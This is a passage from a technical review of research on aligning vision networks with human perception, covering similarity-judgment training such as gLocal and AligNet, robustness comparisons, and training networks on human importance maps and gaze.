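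Earlier findings had suggested that adversarial training helps. Reznik and colleagues describe an experiment on small, simple images in which people tended to agree with adversarially trained networks rather than ordinary ones. They reconcile the results by noting that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs. Farther away, it does not teach the network where a person would draw the line between a lion and a race car.

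### What comparisons of finished networks cannot show

Neither Sucholutsky and Griffiths' comparison nor any of the robustness studies above raised a network's human-likeness and then tested whether it became harder to fool. Training data could affect both human-likeness and robustness, and adjusting for the amount of data may not remove this confound, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that some small, carefully curated datasets give more robust networks than datasets many times larger. Architecture is a similar confound, because Qian and colleagues' networks cluster by family, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths' did.

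Measures of human-likeness can also conflict. Training on larger datasets made networks less like monkeys as measured by decision variable correlation, but earlier researchers had found that it made them more like people as measured by error consistency. Error consistency is how often two observers succeed and fail on the same images beyond what chance would produce. Qian and colleagues traced part of the conflict to accuracy. If two observers' accuracies differ by *d*, their error consistency cannot exceed (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). With a gap of 30 percentage points, the highest possible score is 0.45, however similar their decisions. A network that becomes more accurate on images that people find easy can therefore score as more human-like just because the accuracy gap has narrowed.

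The choice of brain area matters too. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), an untrained network was the best match for macaque primary visual cortex of those tested, whereas training made a large difference in higher areas. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI from ten people watching short clips, and networks with very different designs tied for the best score in most areas. With a linear formula fitted to predict brain activity, the top networks did as well as another person's brain or better, so these scores could not be used to rank them. Even top-ranked networks often failed a stricter test, which requires a network that matches one brain area to match the other areas to the same degree as that area does in other people's brains.

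Fitting can also hide which network produced a set of artificial judgments. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested this with 20 networks. With 4.2 million triplets, the network that had produced the judgments predicted them best in fewer than 80% of simulations, and with 100,000 in fewer than half. Chance is 5%, so a fitted score carries information, but the best-fitting network is often the wrong one. The mistakes were systematic, and one version of CLIP repeatedly gave the best predictions of judgments that other networks had generated. Limiting the fit made the true source easier to identify but made the predictions less accurate.

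### What holds across the measures

Some 2026 results give more support to the idea that good networks converge on human-like representations. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), vision networks that better matched human fMRI also agreed more with one another and generalised better. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that networks whose representations resemble those of other networks tend to be more human-aligned. The adversarially trained networks don't fit this pattern, because they agree closely with each other but not with monkeys. The simplest explanation is that networks can resemble one another either because they have all learned something that brains also represent or because they share a training method.

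General human-likeness is only weakly linked to robustness, whether researchers measure human-likeness with similarity judgments, brain recordings or behaviour. The link is clearer mainly for narrower traits such as reliance on shape. Robust networks also agree with people or monkeys much less than people agree with other people, or monkeys with other monkeys. Even the newest papers test somewhat dated networks. Reznik and colleagues chose their 17 from a February 2025 leaderboard, and the newest networks in Höfling and colleagues' comparison date from the same year. Large multimodal systems released in 2026 might behave differently, though CLIP's results give some reason to doubt that training on more captioned images is enough.

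## Experiments that train vision models on human similarity judgments

To find out whether greater agreement with people causes any benefit, researchers have to increase a network's agreement and then test the network on other tasks. Most similarity experiments use the odd-one-out judgments in THINGS, which had grown to 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people by 2023. Researchers usually adjust a network already trained on a much larger set of images.

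### Why the simplest correction does damage

The simplest method leaves the network's weights alone and moves its representations. It replaces each image's vector *x* with *Wx* + *b*, where *W* is a square matrix and *b* a vector. The similarity of two images *i* and *j* becomes

*S*ᵢⱼ = (*Wx*ᵢ + *b*) · (*Wx*ⱼ + *b*)

and a softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into a probability for each pair. The researcher then chooses *W* and *b* to minimise

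*L*_global + λ‖*W*‖²

Here *L*_global is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the pair that the person kept together. The second term, λ times the sum of the squared entries of *W*, limits overfitting.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, call this the naive transform. It made CLIP agree with people much more often but badly damaged its ability to learn new classes. Of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12.2% had the same nearest neighbour before and after the transform.

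The damage occurs because people mostly compared things from different broad categories, as THINGS has one picture for each kind of object and draws its triplets at random. Fitting a matrix to these judgments rewards it for separating animals from tools, but not for separating spaniels from terriers.

The penalty makes this worse. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for whether a thing is alive and one for its breed, and *W* multiplies them by *w*₁ and *w*₂. If every picture in the human data has a breed coordinate of zero, *w*₂ has no effect on *L*_global. Minimizing the penalty λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) then sets *w*₂ to 0, which erases breed from the representation.

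### Keeping local structure with gLocal

A different penalty avoids this by pulling *W* toward a multiple of the identity matrix *I* rather than toward zero. A multiple of *I* stretches every direction equally, so it leaves relative distances unchanged. The multiple closest to *W* is *cI*, where *c* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*. In the two-coordinate example, the penalty becomes λ(*w*₁ − *w*₂)²/2, so *w*₂ moves to match *w*₁ and the breeds stay apart.

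Muttenthaler and colleagues add a further term that protects each image's neighbours. For every ImageNet image *i*, a softmax over its similarities to all the other images gives a probability distribution that puts the most weight on the closest ones. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be these probabilities in the original space and *q*ᵢⱼ those in the transformed space. The local loss is the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over all pairs of different images:

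*L*_local = −average of *p*ᵢⱼ log *q*ᵢⱼ

The loss rises sharply when an image's close neighbours move away, and hardly changes when two distant groups move relative to each other. The full method, called gLocal, minimises

(1 − α) *L*_global + α *L*_local + λ‖*W* − *cI*‖²

where α sets the balance between agreeing with people and keeping the old neighbours. With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The new penalty without the local loss already achieved 73.7%, so most of the protection comes from the penalty.

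The researchers also compared the spaces one direction at a time. The gLocal representation resembled the naive one along the ten directions in which the images vary most, and the original along the other 758. The table gives results for a large version of CLIP, averaged over the tasks in each row.

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on held-out THINGS objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
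| Classification from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

In anomaly detection, the program has examples of only one class, such as cats, and has to flag anything else. It scores a new image by its distance from the five nearest examples. The table gives the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so chance is 50%. The naive transform helped here because the task depends more on separating broad classes than on telling similar things apart.

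The largest gains in few-shot learning came on tasks that require sorting images into broad categories. Entity-13 groups ImageNet classes into 13 broad ones, and its test images come from subclasses missing from the training examples. All four versions of CLIP improved on it, by 3.7 to 6.6 points. In a similar anomaly detection test on CIFAR-100, which also used different subclasses for training and testing, one version's score rose from 73.7% to 87.1%.

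Muttenthaler and colleagues chose α and λ to give the best agreement with people, without using the later tasks, which makes these gains more convincing. They also fitted gLocal to altered triplets whose odd item was always one that people had not chosen. The representation then either barely changed or became much worse on the later tasks, so the gains seem to depend on the human answers.

However, networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved almost only on the two Entity datasets. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a linear transform can only rearrange concepts a network already represents, and that these networks may lack some of the concepts people use. CLIP seems to have already represented these concepts, but in the wrong arrangement despite its training on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

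### AligNet

The next step was to change the network's own weights. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called AligNet in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in Nature in November 2025. AligNet uses the human data to correct a strong teacher network, which then labels a much larger set of triplets for training student networks. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned two networks directly on the THINGS judgments, which in almost every configuration made them worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example.

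The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with captions. The researchers corrected it with a linear transform and the penalty that pulls *W* toward a multiple of the identity, but the target was now an estimate of how likely people are to choose each pair. An ordinary THINGS label records only which pair one person kept together, not how easy the choice was. The estimates come from VICE, a statistical model fitted to all the judgments. VICE gives every object an average position and a variance on each of a set of dimensions, and the researchers averaged its predictions over 50 random draws of these positions.

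Suppose VICE estimates that people would choose the three pairs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With an ordinary label for the first pair, the loss is −log *q*₁, which keeps falling until the network gives that pair a probability of 1. AligNet instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the estimate of the human probabilities, *q* is the network's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. This is zero when the network also gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the network learns how uncertain people are as well as what they choose. The method is called uncertainty distillation. It raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 66.7%.

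The researchers then passed the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the corrected teacher and sorted them into clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They made ten million triplets, each with two images drawn from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs as soft labels.

Finally, they fine-tuned each student to minimise

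average of Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where *p* now comes from the teacher and *q* from the student. The second term penalises the student's weights θ for moving away from their pretrained values θ₀. The students all had the same basic architecture, the vision transformer, but had learned in different ways: from labels, from captions or from images alone.

### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

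To test the student models, the researchers collected similarity judgments from 473 people in a new dataset called Levels. Each judgment was about a triplet of images. Coarse-grained triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show a single category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and a third from another. Five people judged each triplet.

The table shows how often each network matched the majority answer, before and after fine-tuning. The row for people shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google language model that accepts images, answered the same questions from a written prompt, with no fine-tuning.

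| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (labels) | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa (captions) | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B (captions) | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv1 (images alone) | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
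| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| People | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

All the students scored above the human figure on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets. This doesn't mean they judge similarity better than people do, because a prediction of the average answer matches the majority more often than one person's answer does. On fine-grained triplets, no student reached the human figure, and DINOv1, the best network before fine-tuning, did not improve.

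To separate the effect of the human data from that of copying a strong teacher, Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned the same students with the teacher's original, uncorrected similarities. Correcting the teacher with human judgments added 8 to 19 points over this control on coarse-grained triplets, but 0.1 to 7 on fine-grained ones. That fits the THINGS dataset, which contains mostly comparisons across broad categories. The researchers were surprised that fine-grained agreement improved at all.

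Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched the human figure on coarse-grained triplets without this training. On fine-grained triplets it beat five of the seven fine-tuned students, including two smaller networks that are not in the table. The paper's conclusion that Gemini falls short of AligNet is true only of the coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets.

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. People take longer to judge triplets on which they disagree. Before fine-tuning, the networks' uncertainty about coarse-grained triplets was almost unrelated to people's response times, but afterwards the correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

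### Gains on other tasks, and how much people contributed

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen students to see whether the new representations were more useful. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of four networks and ten datasets. The largest gain was a 2.7-fold rise in DINOv2's accuracy on pictures of pets. Larger networks gained more. With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 points for the smallest of three networks trained on labels, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest.

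BREEDS, the family of benchmarks that includes Entity-13, tests whether a classifier trained on Dalmatians and schnauzers can recognise poodles as dogs. Every student improved on all four BREEDS datasets. However, BREEDS takes its pictures from ImageNet, as AligNet does, which weakens this evidence because fine-tuning could have moved poodles closer to other dogs before the probe was trained. This objection applies less to the gains on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most classifiers misclassify. Those gains averaged 5.6 points and reached 9.5 for one network.

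The control students, which copied the uncorrected teacher, got most of the improvement in one-shot learning. Human data added a small but statistically significant gain. Students that learned from random triplets did much worse than those that learned from clustered ones, while triplets built from ImageNet's class labels worked as well as the clusters. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning from a strong network which two of three images belong together, and this requires no human similarity judgments.

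On BREEDS, Muttenthaler and colleagues see suggestive evidence that the human data contributed more than the teacher did. Even the teacher improved after fine-tuning on triplets that its own corrected version had labelled, and some students beat the teacher on one dataset.

They also trained one network from random weights on the AligNet triplets alone. It nearly matched the pretrained networks on THINGS and on parts of BREEDS, but its accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Similarity judgments can apparently teach a network how things are broadly organised, but not most of the detail it needs to recognise them.

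### Do these models predict how people learn?

A network that represents the world more as people do should also predict what people do in tasks it was not trained to match. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this with 86 networks and two games.

In one game, 91 people decided which of two dinosaurs would like each pictured object as a gift, and learned from feedback. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures and then saw the reward attached to each. Each person was assigned one of three hidden rules, based on how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise from the start.

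For each network, the researchers trained a simple linear model on its representations of the pictures seen so far and used it to predict the next one. They then measured how well these predictions matched the person's actual choices, using

*R*² = 1 − *L*_model / *L*_random

where each *L* is the negative log likelihood of the choices, so a model no better than guessing scores 0. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first game and the top six in the second. Networks with more parameters and more training images also predicted people better.

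gLocal and two other sets of human-aligned models went through the same test. Harmonization, the method of Fel and colleagues, trains a network's saliency maps to match human importance maps. DreamSim measures image similarity and was built by fine-tuning networks such as CLIP on people's judgments about synthetic images. None of the three consistently predicted human choices better than the networks they started from, and DreamSim predicted them worse. Harmonization and gLocal did improve accuracy in the games on average, so a network can get better at a task without getting better at predicting how people do it.

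The gLocal result is particularly informative because gLocal had an advantage in this test. The three hidden properties came from a model of the THINGS odd-one-out judgments, the same judgments gLocal was trained on. Most gLocal models came to resemble the structure behind the games more closely, but they did not reliably come closer to people's choices.

The human datasets may also measure different things. Across the networks, agreement with people in the games correlated at 0.54 with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. It did not correlate with agreement on DreamSim's judgments, which concern fine differences between images, and correlated negatively (−0.48) with agreement on ClickMe's importance maps. Training a model to match one kind of human data can therefore make it match another less well. The study predates AligNet, which might do better.

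### Similarity that depends on context

All the methods so far give each image one fixed position, but people's judgments of similarity change with what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two pictures show vehicles. People who see the three beside a picture of a deer pick the canoe.

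Their method lets the context image change how the others are compared. After a general linear correction, the similarity of images *i* and *j* in context *c* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ, with *A*_c = *B*_cᵀ *B*_c

A single linear layer computes the matrix *B*_c from the context image. *B*_c has 16 or 32 rows, while each image's vector has 768 coordinates, so the model compares images along a small set of directions that depend on the context. Penalties again keep the new similarities close to the original ones.

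The data come from an earlier study in which people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each display into up to six triplets, each made up of the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, with the central picture as context. They dropped triplets with two pictures from the same ImageNet class, which left about 1.25 million. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy on new trials for three networks, before and after AligNet fine-tuning.

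| Network | Unchanged | General correction | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B (labels) | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT-B with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Accounting for context improved on the general correction by 7 to 10 points for every network. For SigLIP, which was trained on captions, the context-sensitive model did almost as well without AligNet as with it, whereas the network trained on labels still needed AligNet to catch up. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on captions already represent the relevant concepts and mainly need them rearranged.

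The conversion to triplets assumes that the two chosen pictures are more like each other than like the rejected one, although people only said that both resembled the central picture. Born and colleagues acknowledge this. They report no tests on other tasks, so we don't know whether context-sensitive similarity makes a network more useful. Their results do show that any fixed representation misses a large part of human similarity judgments.

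### What similarity training costs, task by task

The unconstrained transform reduced capability by far the most, lowering five-shot classification accuracy by 12 to 20 points across three versions of CLIP. gLocal and AligNet raised average performance, and the drops that remained were small and mostly on tasks that don't depend on broad categories.

gLocal made the two CLIP models trained on the largest caption datasets slightly worse at fine distinctions, lowering their five-shot accuracy by about 0.5 points on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and about 1 point on a set of textures. AligNet changed low-level perception very little. Most student models became slightly better at judging small, distorted image patches, though DINOv1 became significantly worse on one of the two subsets.

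Fine-tuning with AligNet also helps little with noise, blur and artistic style. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, and by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, but the SigLIP networks lost a little on both. Other training methods sometimes do better. An adversarially trained network scored 50.7% on ImageNet-R, against 40.2% for a network of the same size trained on labels and then fine-tuned with AligNet. On ImageNet-A, the adversarially trained network scored only 8.8% and the AligNet network 15.2%. An ordinary CLIP network reached 50% on ImageNet-A, more than SigLIP's 37% after AligNet.

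Gains also shrink as the starting network improves. SigLIP2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, benefited less from AligNet, and the effect on the robustness tests was negligible or negative. If this continues, better performance will become a weaker reason to use similarity training on the best models, and the case for it will depend more on whether it improves interpretability.

The extra compute is modest. gLocal fits one matrix and one vector on top of a frozen network. AligNet updates every weight, and one pass through its ten million triplets processes 30 million images, equal to about 23 passes through ImageNet. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training on a hundredth of the triplets kept most of the benefit. The tests mainly cover classification and anomaly detection, so they don't show how this training affects a larger system, such as a chatbot that uses one of these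 networks to process images.

### Is the result more interpretable?

The AligNet paper describes the fine-tuned networks' representations as more interpretable, and Google DeepMind (2025) called the work a step toward more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems. The direct evidence for interpretability is a set of plots that project 85,000 ImageNet images onto the few directions along which each network's representations vary most, with points colored by broad category. The categories overlapped before fine-tuning. Afterwards, animals and food each had their own region, separate from a group of clothes, furniture and musical instruments. The first 5 to 15 directions also accounted for more of the total variation than before.

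Distance measurements support the plots, with images from the same category moving closer together and those from different broad categories moving apart. Before fine-tuning, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, color or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. People also judged cases where an AligNet student disagreed with a control network that had not learned from human data, and every participant agreed with the student more often.

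These results show that the representation's broad layout makes more sense to people, since an image's neighbours are more often things of the same general kind. But the last check again measures agreement about similarity, and the plots use category labels that the researchers supplied. The gLocal and AligNet experiments don't test whether people can name what a feature responds to, predict a network's answer or find the cause of an error.

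The training objective also doesn't push individual units toward nameable concepts. Both methods learn from dot products, which don't change when the space is rotated, so the human-similarity part of the loss is the same whether one unit represents "animal" or that concept is spread across hundreds of units. Among these solutions, the penalties favor those close to the original network, whose units were no easier to name. Born and colleagues' method has a related problem, since by their own account it reweights arbitrary directions in the space, while human attention shifts among a fixed set of dimensions.

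## Experiments that train models to look where people look

A network can represent a husky as similar to a wolf, as people do, while relying on the snow behind the animals. Feature importance maps record which parts of a picture a person used, which similarity judgments don't. Several groups have therefore trained networks to base their answers on the same image regions as people, hoping the networks will stop relying on spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. Some also hope that people will find such networks easier to understand.

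### Collecting maps from people

In the game ClickMe, a player uncovers parts of a picture for a network to recognise. The network has seven seconds, and the player gets more points for a faster answer. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) reports that 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps. The players mostly uncovered the faces of animals and the front ends of vehicles.

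To check that these parts matter, Linsley and colleagues briefly showed photographs to 120 people, who had about half a second to say whether each contained an animal. When the photographs showed only the parts that ClickMe players had ranked highest, people reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible. When the parts were chosen using maps from another dataset, SALICON, people needed the whole picture to do as well. SALICON records where people move a mouse while viewing pictures with no particular task, as a cheap substitute for eye tracking. The parts of a picture that attract attention are evidently not always the parts that identify an object.

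Eye trackers record fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. They are expensive to use at scale, and fixations are hard to interpret because people also look at things to rule them out. In medicine, an expert can outline the relevant region instead. *Learning to Look* (2025) avoids human annotation by using maps from a vision-language model prompted with phrases such as "a photo of a digit", but this trains the network to match another model's estimate of the relevant region.

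### Computing a network's own map

The usual measure of where a network looks is the saliency map, also called a gradient map. If *S* is the network's score for a label and *x*_d is the brightness of pixel *d*, the map shows the size of the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*_d at every pixel. A single backward pass computes the whole map, which is important because training needs a new map for each image at every step.

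Another kind of map can be made from the attention weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most recent vision and language models. A transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention weights set how much each patch draws on the others. A method called attention rollout combines these weights across layers into one map, which can disagree with the same network's gradient map.

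### Penalising reliance on irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask people to mark the inputs that should not affect the answer. Training then minimises

−Σ log *p*(correct label) + λ₁ Σ (*A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here *A*ₙ_d is 1 if someone marked pixel *d* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, *p*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives to label *k*, and θ stands for the network's weights. The term with λ₁ grows when the output is sensitive to a marked pixel. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients at relevant pixels, because those gradients can rightly be small when the network is far from changing its answer.

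Their clearest test, Decoy MNIST, uses pictures of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the test score rose to about 96%, the network's normal level on digits without squares.

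The method needs few marked images in simple cases. In one set of tiny artificial images, either of two rules gave the right answer, and without marks, networks always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made the networks learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows in advance which cue is spurious, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalising each for using the pixels that earlier ones relied on most, and let an expert choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy.

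### The neural harmonizer

Linsley and colleagues trained networks to attend to the regions people chose. They gave ResNet-50 an attention module that learns to amplify some parts of the image and suppress others, and added a loss that penalizes the distance between the module's output and the ClickMe map. On a reduced training set of about 300,000 images, the maps lowered the error rate from 53.9% to 49.3%. Rough boxes drawn around the objects helped less. Applying the maps directly to a ResNet-50 without the module did not help.

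The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues works on standard networks because it trains the gradient map itself. It adds the following term to the ordinary classification loss:

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ [*z*(*P*ᵢ(*g*))]⁺ − [*z*(*P*ᵢ(φ))]⁺ ‖

where *g* is the network's map and φ the human one. *P*ᵢ produces version *i* of a map, each version being a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. The function *z* rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its pattern counts, and the + sets negative values to zero, leaving the regions of above-average importance.

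The shrunken versions allow for imprecise human clicks. Suppose a player clicks beside a dog's nose and the network's gradient peaks on the nose. At full resolution the click and the peak don't overlap, so the network gets no credit for being close. In a smaller version they fall into the same cell and match.

Before training any networks, Fel and colleagues scored 84 existing ones on their scale, where 100% means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Agreement rose with ImageNet accuracy up to a point, peaking at 38% for DenseNet121, and then fell. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. The pattern persisted when the researchers shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so noisier maps in newer networks don't fully explain it.

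Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with the harmonizer. Agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% in a vision transformer (ViT), and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet50 also gained on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained little accuracy. Training on human maps can therefore improve both agreement and accuracy, so the trade-off across existing networks is not inevitable. They did not test networks as large as CLIP, which might need more human maps.

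Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report the same rise and fall in a newer comparison. The best network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Adversarial training had not, however, made networks more like the monkeys in Qian and colleagues' study.

### Expert masks and medical images

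Medical images are a harder test than Decoy MNIST, which has one obvious spurious cue in a known place. A network trained on medical images may pick up features of the hospital or scanner that happen to go with a disease. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) compares several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside a region that an expert has outlined. These methods improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the networks whose saliency maps moved closest to the experts' regions did not reliably generalise best.

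The paper suggests that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, if one hospital's scanner makes every image slightly brighter, the cue is in every pixel, including those inside the expert's outline, so masking the background cannot remove it. The improvement is a reason to use expert masks, but a corrected map is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

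### Gaze and rationales in newer models

Researchers have recently applied the idea to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded people's gaze in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects or searched crowded scenes. A large model used each question and the person's fixations to write a chain of reasoning in which each step pointed to a place in the image. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on these chains, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and used no gaze data.

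The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. The gaze score measures how much better the model's points predict human fixations than a uniform guess would. A score of one bit means that, on average, the points make each fixation twice as likely as the uniform guess does. People predicted one another's fixations at 1.97 bits.

| How the training data used gaze | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gaze score | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze score |
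|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, with fixations from other trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| A step for selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as optional suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

A model trained to imitate every fixation was much less accurate than one trained without gaze data. It was no more accurate than a model trained to imitate fixations from unrelated trials, so the content of the gaze did not improve accuracy in that case. Treating fixations as suggestions raised accuracy by about one point, but this gain disappeared after reinforcement learning.

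The suggestions had a more lasting effect on where the model pointed. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of its points fell on or near the thing it was describing, compared with 79.8% without gaze. A language model rated the points, and two people who checked a sample agreed with 87% to 90% of its ratings. More accurate pointing makes the reasoning easier to check, though the answer may still depend on other parts of the image.

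*Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of people operating a two-armed robot. One version of the robot's control model had an extra loss that pulled its internal attention toward the recorded gaze. Average success on six tasks rose from 26.3% to 33.3%, but success fell from 42% to 20% at folding towels and from 16% to 8% at clearing a table. Drawing a crosshair on the camera image at the gaze point raised the average to 56.0%. In use, a small network predicted where a person would look, so the robot needed no eye tracker. As in the vision-language experiment, human gaze helped more as an input to the model than as a target for its attention.

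For language models, the closest equivalent to an importance map is a rationale, a written explanation of why an answer is right. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tests models trained on human-written rationales to explain their answers. The effect of this training depended on the model and the task. Larger models within a family benefited more, but with plenty of training data, training on rationales could make a model rely more on spurious cues.

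### A map shows where, not what

A network that relies on shape and one that relies on texture may classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin differently, even if their saliency maps both highlight the animal and ignore the background. Both maps look sensible, but neither shows whether the network used shape or texture.

Even a map of named inputs can mislead if it shows the size of each input's influence but not its direction. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care, so they did well in the data. A doctor would mark asthma as relevant and so would see nothing wrong with such a map.

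Fel and colleagues tested whether networks that look where people look also make similar use of what is there. They showed 199 people photographs with only some of the important pixels visible and asked whether each contained an animal. They gave the networks the same task and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels were shown. Among the networks without harmonizer training, how closely a network matched people on this task correlated at 0.51 with how closely it matched ClickMe maps. The correlation with Clicktionary maps was only 0.21 and was not statistically significant. The harmonized ViT came much closer to the human pattern than the ordinary one, although its training had not targeted this behaviour. Training a network on where to look can therefore change how it uses the evidence, but a matching map alone does not show that this change has happened.

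Maps have also been of limited help to the people who read them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites one study in which they did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers and another in which they helped only slightly. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that such maps were enough to find biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. One possible reason he gives is that the networks reason too differently from people, which the harmonizer addresses. The other, which it does not address, is that the maps leave out what the network detects at the places they mark.

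### How a map can look right when the computation is wrong

An attention map can agree better with human fixations without any change to the network. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blurring the models' attention maps raised their measured agreement with human fixations by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the highest possible score. The maps were blurred after the models had answered, so the blurring could not have changed the answers. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the measure still distinguished between them, but small gains in agreement may reflect only smoother maps.

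Training on a gradient map can also, in principle, reward a network for hiding its reliance on a cue. Suppose the brightness *b* of a corner square is always 0 or 1, and a hidden unit computes

*h* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−20(*b* − 0.5)))

The unit is almost fully off for a black square and almost fully on for a white one, so later layers can base the whole answer on it. Its slope is 5 at *b* = 0.5 but only about 0.0009 at 0 and 1, the values that occur in the data. So the gradient map is nearly blank at the square and the penalty of Ross and colleagues is close to zero, even though the square determines the answer. Their network evidently did not learn such a unit on Decoy MNIST, since its accuracy recovered when the shades were random.

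The measured effect of this training also depends on the type of map. The harmonizer greatly changed the ViT's gradient maps but barely changed its attention rollouts, whose correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.38 for the harmonized network and 0.393 for the ordinary one. Someone who looked only at the attention maps would have concluded that training had failed, even though the network's behaviour had become more human-like.

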